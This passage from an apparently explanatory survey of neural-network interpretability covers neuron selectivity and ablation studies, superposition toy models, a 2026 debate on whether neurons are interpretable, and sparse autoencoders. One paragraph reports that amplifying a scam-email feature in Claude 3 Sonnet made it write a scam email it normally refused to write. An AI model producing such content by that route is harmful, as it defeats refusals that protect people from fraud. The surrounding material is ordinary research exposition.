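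Random mixtures of neurons gave results that looked just as meaningful as those from single neurons. With handwritten digits, one neuron picked out digits with a rounded stroke at the bottom, and one random mixture picked out twos with a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units". If that is right, labelling a neuron doesn't show that the neuron is special, because any random mixture would have got an equally good label.

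The evidence for this was thin, however, consisting of a few rows of images judged similar by eye. Almost any direction would pass such a test if the layer merely placed similar images close together, because the images furthest out in any direction would then tend to resemble each other.

Bau and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a count. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which turns their activations into 256 new numbers, each a mixture of the old ones. With two neurons, one for lamps and one for dogs, a 45-degree rotation would give two new numbers proportional to "lamp plus dog" and "dog minus lamp". Neither means much alone, but together they contain the same information as the original activations, because rotating them back recovers the originals.

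The rotation cannot affect the network's performance. If the rest of the network computes g(f(x)) from the layer's activations f(x), and Q is the rotation, then applying the reverse rotation Qᵀ to Qf(x) before g gives identical answers. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer different concepts than the original, whereas it should have matched as many if meaning were spread evenly over all directions. Partial rotations gave intermediate results, with fewer matches the further the layer was rotated.

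This is good evidence that training had lined up meaningful properties with individual neurons in that layer. It is compatible with the earlier observation, since a fifth of the count remained after a full random rotation, and some random directions evidently do match a concept. The result does not show that networks need the alignment, because the rotated network is just as accurate by construction. Batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in another version of AlexNet, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%.

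### Whether selective neurons matter

A neuron may line up with lamps without contributing much to the answer. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all the other classes. The index is 0.8 for a unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else, and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

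They then removed units one at a time in three image networks and measured how much the error on test images increased. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from its removal was 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an 11-layer network for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important, mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

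Other experiments in the paper suggested that networks that perform better on new images rely less on single units. As Morcos and colleagues removed more units, networks trained to memorise randomly labelled images lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images tolerated removals better than the five that did worst. The researchers warned that analysing highly selective units "may be misleading".

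Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the measurements but disputed the conclusion. Three of them, Bolei Zhou, David Bau and Antonio Torralba, had also worked on *Network Dissection*, and DARPA's explainable AI programme paid for part of the new study. They argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. If the drop for youth hostels is 23 percentage points, it lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel it out.

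Many other units behaved like the bed unit. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Selectivity, which had been a poor predictor of overall damage, predicted the damage to the worst-hit class fairly well.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of any change to a network. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions, using the same kind of rotation as in *Network Dissection*. Accuracy in the worst-hit class consistently fell less than when they ablated real units. Removing the ten units that mattered most for a class reduced its accuracy by more than 40% on average, while removing ten random units made a negligible difference. The labels were still an imperfect guide to function because, as Leavitt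 and Morcos point out, the class most affected by removing a unit was not always the one for which the unit was selective.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation has a weakness that affects both sides of this argument. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one changes little, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant. Ablation also tests only a trained network, whose other parts developed alongside the removed neuron, so it cannot show whether a network has to develop selective neurons.

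Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added the selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

When α is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity; a positive α has the opposite effect. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training. The researchers trained 20 networks for each value of α, each from a different random starting point.

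| Network and images | Setting | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | α = 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | α = −3 | 0.12 | about the same as at α = 0 |

Moderately reducing selectivity slightly improved this network's accuracy, and cutting selectivity to a third did no harm. In ResNet20, a smaller network, the researchers could reduce average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, while reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2%. Training for more selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting they tried, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

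The penalty applies to individual neurons, so training could satisfy it by moving the selectivity into directions that mix several neurons, as a rotation does. To check, the researchers searched each layer for the weighted sums of neurons with the highest selectivity. Those maxima also fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that the networks had really become less selective. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. This makes sense because a network that classifies images has to separate the classes somewhere before the output.

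The result was strong evidence against the idea that accurate networks must have class-selective neurons. It showed less about what such neurons do in a network that already has them. A network trained without a bed detector may recognise bedrooms in some other way, but the network that Zhou and colleagues studied still relied on its bed detector. Leavitt and Morcos also tested only image classifiers, and acknowledged that their findings might not carry over to other tasks or more naturalistic data.

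### What the two sides were measuring

Much of the disagreement came from treating selectivity and causal importance as the same property. The plural unit in the grammar model has both properties, since it responds to one thing and accuracy collapses without it. Many units in the digit network of Morcos and colleagues were highly selective, but removing them had little effect. In their network for small photographs, some of the most important units were among the least selective.

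A neuron's importance also depends on which output is considered. The bed unit matters little on average across all places but a great deal for youth hostels. Importance also has at least two senses, since a neuron may influence the output without being necessary for good performance. Setting the sentiment neuron to a chosen value changes what the model writes, but the evidence that removing it makes the model perform worse is weak.

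A neuron can also have a clear meaning without being highly selective for one class. For example, in a network with ten classes, four of which are furry animals, a unit that detects fur might average 0.8 on those four and 0 on the rest. Its selectivity index would be only 0.5. A detector for horizontal edges might score close to 0. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for features of this kind, and that their results might not carry over to it. The same limit applies to the networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained. A low index rules out neurons that stand for whole classes, but not neurons that detect fur, edges or wheels.

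### What was settled by 2020

The strong version of the first claim holds that no tool will find a stable meaning in single neurons because they have none. It had been refuted by 2019 at the latest, and the number units are the best counterexample. *Network Dissection* had already made the claim implausible for image networks, although its evidence was correlational. A year after that paper, ablations of the bed and waterfall units added evidence from interventions.

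The weaker version, that existing tools found no stable meaning in most neurons, is harder to judge. It looks wrong for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, where raters accepted a human description for three quarters of the units. For language models it was still a fair summary. Researchers had found one sentiment neuron among 4,096 units, a few grammatical units among 1,300, and some cells that track quotation marks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reported that some units in an image network mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

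Even the labels in image networks covered only part of what a neuron does. A description based on the top 0.5% of positions leaves out the other 99.5%, where lower activations can still affect the next layer. Szegedy and colleagues had made a similar complaint about inspecting the top images. *Network Dissection* also kept only the best-matching concept for each unit, even if several passed the threshold, so it could count a unit that responded to both horses and dogs as a detector of just one of them. Polysemantic neurons later became one of the main reasons to study directions instead, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains.

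Some researchers responded to the doubts by studying a few neurons in extreme detail, hoping to put at least those cases beyond dispute, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Others stopped treating the neuron as the natural unit of analysis, so they no longer took a layer of unreadable neurons as proof that the layer itself was unreadable. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a "unit" can be any single number computed from the input, including a weighted sum of neurons.

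## Why a neuron can respond to unrelated things

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and concluded that there was no feature common to all three. Their main evidence was feature visualisation, a technique that repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise one neuron's activation. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

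The same researchers thought that most neurons could be understood. They had argued with unusual care that a family of neurons in InceptionV1 detects curves, with each neuron tuned to one orientation. When they rotated a curve, one detector gradually stopped firing as the next began. The weights leading into each detector formed the shape of a curve. When they set the weights by hand according to their theory, the resulting detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

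Polysemantic neurons were a problem for this approach because it relies on interpreting the weights between neurons. Suppose a neuron that responds to cats and cars has a positive weight to a neuron that responds to pets and lorries. The weight could be there because cats are evidence of pets or because cars resemble lorries, but because it is a single number, it also links cats to lorries. If each neuron responded to five things, one weight would cover 25 possible connections.

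A circuit in the same network suggested why such neurons form. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. It feeds several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, rather than feeding another car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the later mixing did not look like a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can determine which is present.

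### Storing more features than there are neurons

Nelson Elhage and colleagues tested whether this could work in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, W is a table of weights, h is the shorter list and x′ is the attempt to recover x. Wᵀ is the same table used in the opposite direction, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. In the artificial data, each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

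The smallest case has two features and a single number, h, to store them in. If W gives the features weights 1 and −1, then h = x₁ − x₂. When only the first feature is present, at 0.6, h is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0. When only the second is present, at 0.6, h is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. The network can therefore recover either feature when it occurs alone. It fails when they occur together, since two equal values cancel out and both outputs are zero.

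Suppose a network represents five equally important features in two dimensions. W gives each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, and h is the sum of the arrows for the features that are present, each scaled by the feature's value. The network recovers a feature by measuring how far h extends along that feature's arrow. If the arrows are evenly spaced, they point to the corners of a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours.

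If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, its own reading is 1. Its two neighbours read cos 72° = 0.31, and the two features further round read cos 144° = −0.81. The ReLU changes the five readings from

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

to

1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31

The larger errors are gone because they were negative. A negative bias can remove the smaller ones too. It also lowers the correct reading, but longer arrows can make up for that. With arrows of length about 1.20 and a bias of about −0.45, the output is exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. However, the same settings turn a true value of 0.5 into 0.28.

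The network could instead give two features a dimension each and drop the other three. If one feature chosen at random is present at value 1, the average squared error is then 3/5, or 0.6. The pentagon without a bias has an error of 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. Without the ReLU, its error would be 1.5, and shortening the arrows could reduce that only to 0.6, no better than dropping three features. Elhage and colleagues found more generally that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

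This comparison assumes that one feature is present at a time. If features 1 and 3 are both present at value 1, the pentagon gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is present in 10% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 8%. If each is present in 1%, this happens in about 0.1%. Storing an extra feature helps whenever that feature appears, but most of the confusion arises only when features appear together, so superposition is worthwhile when features are rare.

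The trained networks behaved accordingly. In an experiment with five features of unequal importance, a network whose features were always present kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement is far more useful in real layers, which have thousands of dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

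Someone who examined the pentagon one coordinate at a time would find it unreadable. If feature 1 points along the horizontal axis, for example, three features raise the horizontal coordinate and two lower it. But each of the five directions has an exact meaning, because the experimenters defined the features. Superposition therefore explains polysemantic neurons without making networks opaque. Neurons are the wrong units, but a description in terms of directions could still be short and accurate. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to look for those directions in real networks, where nobody knows the features in advance.

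Even if the feature directions were known, the weights between features could mislead. In the pentagon, WᵀW gives a weight of 0.31 between neighbouring features, which looks like a connection but only reflects a lack of dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, called such interference a central issue for understanding a model's circuits in general, and not only its behaviour on one example.

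It was always uncertain how far the toy model applies to real networks. Its features are known and, in most of the experiments, independent, and the experimenter sets how rare they are. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize". The original model also has no neurons in the usual sense. Rotating its hidden coordinates changes nothing, so features need not line up with individual coordinates. When the researchers added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes individual coordinates matter, many hidden neurons represented a single feature and others represented several.

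### Mixed neurons without crowding

A neuron can also respond to several unrelated features when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose one neuron responds to lamps and another to dogs. Rotating the layer makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions stay at right angles, so the features are not in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by whether feature directions overlap, not by which features each neuron responds to.

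Another possible cause is chance during training. Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a neuron can come to respond to unrelated features even when there are more than enough neurons for every feature. Because weights start out random, two features may both begin most strongly connected to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections instead of separating them. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. The effect depends on the features rarely appearing together. Otherwise, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues presented this as an addition to the usual explanation, and both causes could operate in the same network.

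A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated things when it is responding to a single word with several meanings. A neuron that responds to the word "bank", for example, will appear to respond to both rivers and finance. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a flaw in existing measures of polysemanticity, because earlier researchers had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word.

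These explanations lead to different predictions. If crowding is the cause, a larger network should have fewer mixed neurons, and the meanings that share a neuron should rarely occur together. If chance is the cause, a second training run should produce different mixtures. The toy model's arrangements were not entirely arbitrary, since it tended to give opposite directions to two features that never occurred together. Shi and colleagues found that nobody had measured how much each cause contributes in trained networks. Most of the field used superposition as its working hypothesis because it was plausible and had a precise model behind it.

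### Rereading the cat and car neuron

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped propose superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. He revisited the examples from *Zoom In*, on which he had been the second author, and concluded that he and his colleagues had misread them. He called the essay a working hypothesis. He wrote it at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so stands to gain if he is right. The company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

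Cammarata now thinks unit 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car both have. The Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that the unit also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. V-shaped flames also activate it, and round shapes suppress it. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than 100 neurons of this kind, each responding to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects have in common.

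This is better evidence than a resemblance between two pictures, since almost any two objects share something. The V-shape idea also predicts that the neuron will respond to things that were not on the original list and that some animals will not activate it. But the V shape may not fully explain the neuron's responses. The images from feature visualisation contained whiskers and shiny metal, which a pure V detector would not need, and a V is a less obvious description of cat legs. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars and that the V is their common feature. A neuron that detects pointed shapes but responds especially strongly to cats and cars would fit both the old and the new evidence.

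Cammarata objects that storing cars among dog neurons in the car circuit is only useful if a later neuron recovers the car from the mixture, as Wᵀ does in the toy model. He found that no later neuron does this, and he knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way. If he is right about this circuit, the original demonstration of superposition in a real network fails, although superposition could still occur elsewhere.

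He attributes much of the remaining difficulty to the design of InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and the same network size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, but these did not combine unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

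The result for the last layer is strong evidence that mixed neurons are avoidable, at least in a network of this size. The broad car neurons are harder to interpret, because the toy model can also produce something like them. When Elhage and colleagues used pairs of features that always occurred together, and made them common enough, the toy model merged each pair into a single direction that represented their sum. When the pairs were very rare, it kept all the features separate and let their directions overlap. So a small network that groups cars together might still store rarer features in superposition.

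Cammarata attributes neurons with several meanings to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and extends it to nearby things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the web addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr", according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the essay.

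### From 1.7% to 90%

The estimate that attracted most attention was for "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can have a large positive or a large negative value, and a pole is one of these two sides. In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Because these percentages count poles, a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something different when negative can count as two poles with one job each.

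The essay compares this with the roughly 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata and others at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023. They had a language model write a label for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

| Audit | Model | Criterion | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron's label predicts its activations well | 1.7% |
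| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | about 90% |

As Mowshowitz also pointed out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The model, the unit and the criterion all changed. The second row of the table, which the Hindustan Times reported, keeps the model the same. Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance in choosing the neurons cannot explain a difference of 68 points. The new tools may have found meanings that the old ones missed, or the new criterion may be easier to meet, and we cannot tell which from the figures alone. Either way, GPT-2 XL's neurons did not change between 2023 and 2026, so 1.7% was never a good estimate of how many of them have a main meaning.

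Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on judgement. It varies with how weak an activation the auditor includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and the auditor has to decide whether to count them. The figure also varies with what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one meaning or two. When he considered only strong activations, in smaller samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a weaker condition than having a single function. He included a figure only because early readers wanted one.

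Other methods give very different counts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language-model agents to break down a neuron's responses into simple conditions and then group similar ones. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8b, an early version found an average of about five groups per neuron. One of its examples separates words that express causation in context from prepositions, though someone else might count both as one main job. The models differ too, so the result does not contradict Cammarata's, but it shows that the number of meanings in a neuron depends heavily on how finely one divides them.

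### Testing the descriptions

A technical companion by Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and relied less on people's impressions of what a neuron means. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

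The researchers first tested how much of a neuron's activity matters by setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts to zero on each run of the model. The model's loss in predicting the next token rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This makes the problem more manageable, because a description of a neuron can leave out most of its weak activations without losing much. It also addresses part of the earlier concern about labels based on top activations.

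The result does not distinguish between superposition and Cammarata's alternative, because superposition also works best when features are rare. A neuron for cats and cars would rarely activate strongly on either account. The result does limit how much useful information a network could store in weak activations spread over many neurons. But a small average loss can still hide a large loss on a few inputs, as when removing the bed detector mainly affected youth hostels.

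Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's meanings by tracing which earlier parts of the model made it fire and which later parts used its output, then grouping cases with similar connections into "modes". Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. It is unclear whether this makes the neuron polysemantic, because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado" and Colorado has many tornadoes.

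AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A language model that had only the description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A language model also used the description to guess the neuron's value token by token when it was strongly active. Putting these guesses in place of the real values repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that such a repair could achieve.
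- With the description as a guide, it was possible to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is the most informative of these, because it comes from an intervention and concerns how the rest of the model uses the neuron's output. The 95% comes from a fairly easy test. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description would separate the two groups. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah. Together, the three tests show that the descriptions are largely right about strong activations, which arguably matters more for predicting the model than whether a neuron has one meaning. They don't show that it does, because a description such as "cat faces or the fronts of cars" could pass all three.

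Any claim that neurons are special also needs a comparison with other directions in the same layer. According to Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021, as Szegedy and colleagues had before them, that the inputs that most activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those that most activate a real neuron. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random-direction baselines in their study of modes. The earlier rotation experiment on AlexNet found a large advantage for neurons, but it used an image classifier and a fixed list of concepts.

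The essay's conclusions are more cautious than its title. It describes some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic" and claims only that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions that a short description can cover. That would make neurons useful units even if superposition turned out to be common.

### How much can one meaning include?

People outside interpretability research received the essay enthusiastically. Roon, an anonymous OpenAI employee, thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, saw it as a possible breakthrough but warned that Cammarata might be wrong about the result or what it means. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic, and an observer quoted by Mowshowitz said that many of them, including Leo Gao, considered the work merely fine.

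Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reported. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

Recursive generalisation explains how the meanings of the "do it yourself" neuron came to share it, which improves on calling them unrelated. But someone reading a circuit still has to know whether the neuron fired because of the letters "iy" or because of home repairs. If later neurons treat the two in the same way, the reader can ignore the difference, and the neuron has one function. Otherwise, the old problem of multiplying connections returns, however naturally the meanings came to share the neuron. Cammarata suggests treating such a neuron as having a few grouped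 meanings, which Nanda could fairly call polysemantic. The modes in the companion paper are a better answer because they depend on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, not on whether a person can think of a phrase that covers all its meanings.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. He told the Hindustan Times that making sense of some of what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something different, and possibly dangerous, when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Nobody would discover this by examining either neuron alone, and examining every pair in GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, would mean examining about 47 billion pairs.

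## Extracting features from language models with sparse autoencoders

From 2023, researchers mainly used sparse autoencoders to find feature directions in real language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them.

### How the method works

The researcher runs a language model on a large amount of text and records one layer's activations at every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each record is a list of 2,304 numbers. An encoder turns this list into a much longer one that is mostly zeros, and a decoder turns the longer list back into an approximation of the original:

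z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the recorded activation, z is the long list and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer's space, and zⱼ determines how much of direction j is added to the reconstruction. Researchers call these directions features, though the main dispute is whether they are the model's own features. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 features and use about 160 for each token.

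Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

over all the recorded activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the values in z, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and one of its activations is (3, 4). The autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activation exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours using a single feature. Reducing the 5 to 4.95 would lower the total loss further, because the error would be only 0.0025 and the penalty would fall to 0.495. Some later designs avoid this bias towards small values by dropping the penalty. TopK keeps only the k largest values in z, and JumpReLU sets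 a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold.

In this example, the autoencoder could also learn a feature that the model doesn't use. The model might compute with the first two directions as separate features that often occur together in this proportion. The autoencoder would still use the third direction, because the loss penalizes two numbers more than one. The loss depends on how briefly and accurately the autoencoder describes activations, not on what later layers do with them. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) accordingly describes these features as entries in a dictionary fitted after training and "not native components of the model".

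### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their main autoencoder had 4,096 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. When they set a Base64 feature to a high value, the model wrote text that looked like Base64. Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions made the model's predictions worse by only 21% as much as setting all the neurons to zero.

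In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest of their three autoencoders had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They measured how good the reconstructions were by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

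A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Their autoencoders scored at least 0.65.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Strengthening a feature for scam emails made the model write a scam email, which it normally refused to do. These interventions show that the features can control the output, but such large changes reveal less about what a feature does at its usual values.

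In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Many of the abilities that distinguish GPT-4 from weaker models probably depend on what the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

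Explained variance does not show how important the unexplained part of an activation is, because even a small part may matter greatly to later layers. Templeton and colleagues found more direct evidence that their autoencoders missed some of what the model knew. Claude could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder. Adding features was also inefficient, since about 65% of that autoencoder's 34 million features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

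### Searching for features that the experimenters know

Nobody can check the features extracted from a real model against a correct list. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four common autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number to use for each activation.

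When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found three out of 3,200. A feature counted as found if the cosine similarity between its true and learned directions exceeded 0.8, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features, so the task was feasible.

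In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Explained variance was 0.71, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other designs found 7–9%. Almost all the features they found were common.

A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a published benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best while the others recovered features poorly. Finding the true directions is NP-hard in general, like rule extraction, and may have no unique answer without further assumptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Cui and colleagues in which autoencoders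 cannot fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely rare.

### Random autoencoders and random models

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well autoencoders perform on real activations when their training is restricted. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The researchers trained all three versions on 500 million tokens and compared them with ordinary autoencoders.

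The probing test picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from other text, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new examples. Guessing scores 0.50. The editing test copies feature values from one input into another, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan. It averages two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, such as the language people speak in Paris. These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

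| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had a language model label a sample of features and tested whether the labels predicted which passages activated those features. The labels were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% of the time for the version with nearly random directions. The partly random autoencoders had features with labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

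The claim in the paper's abstract that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong, because it relies on the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the trained version on all of them. In the full set of 30 comparisons across two models, trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone. By that standard, the autoencoder with random directions achieved very little. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, so the comparison there shows little about either kind of autoencoder.

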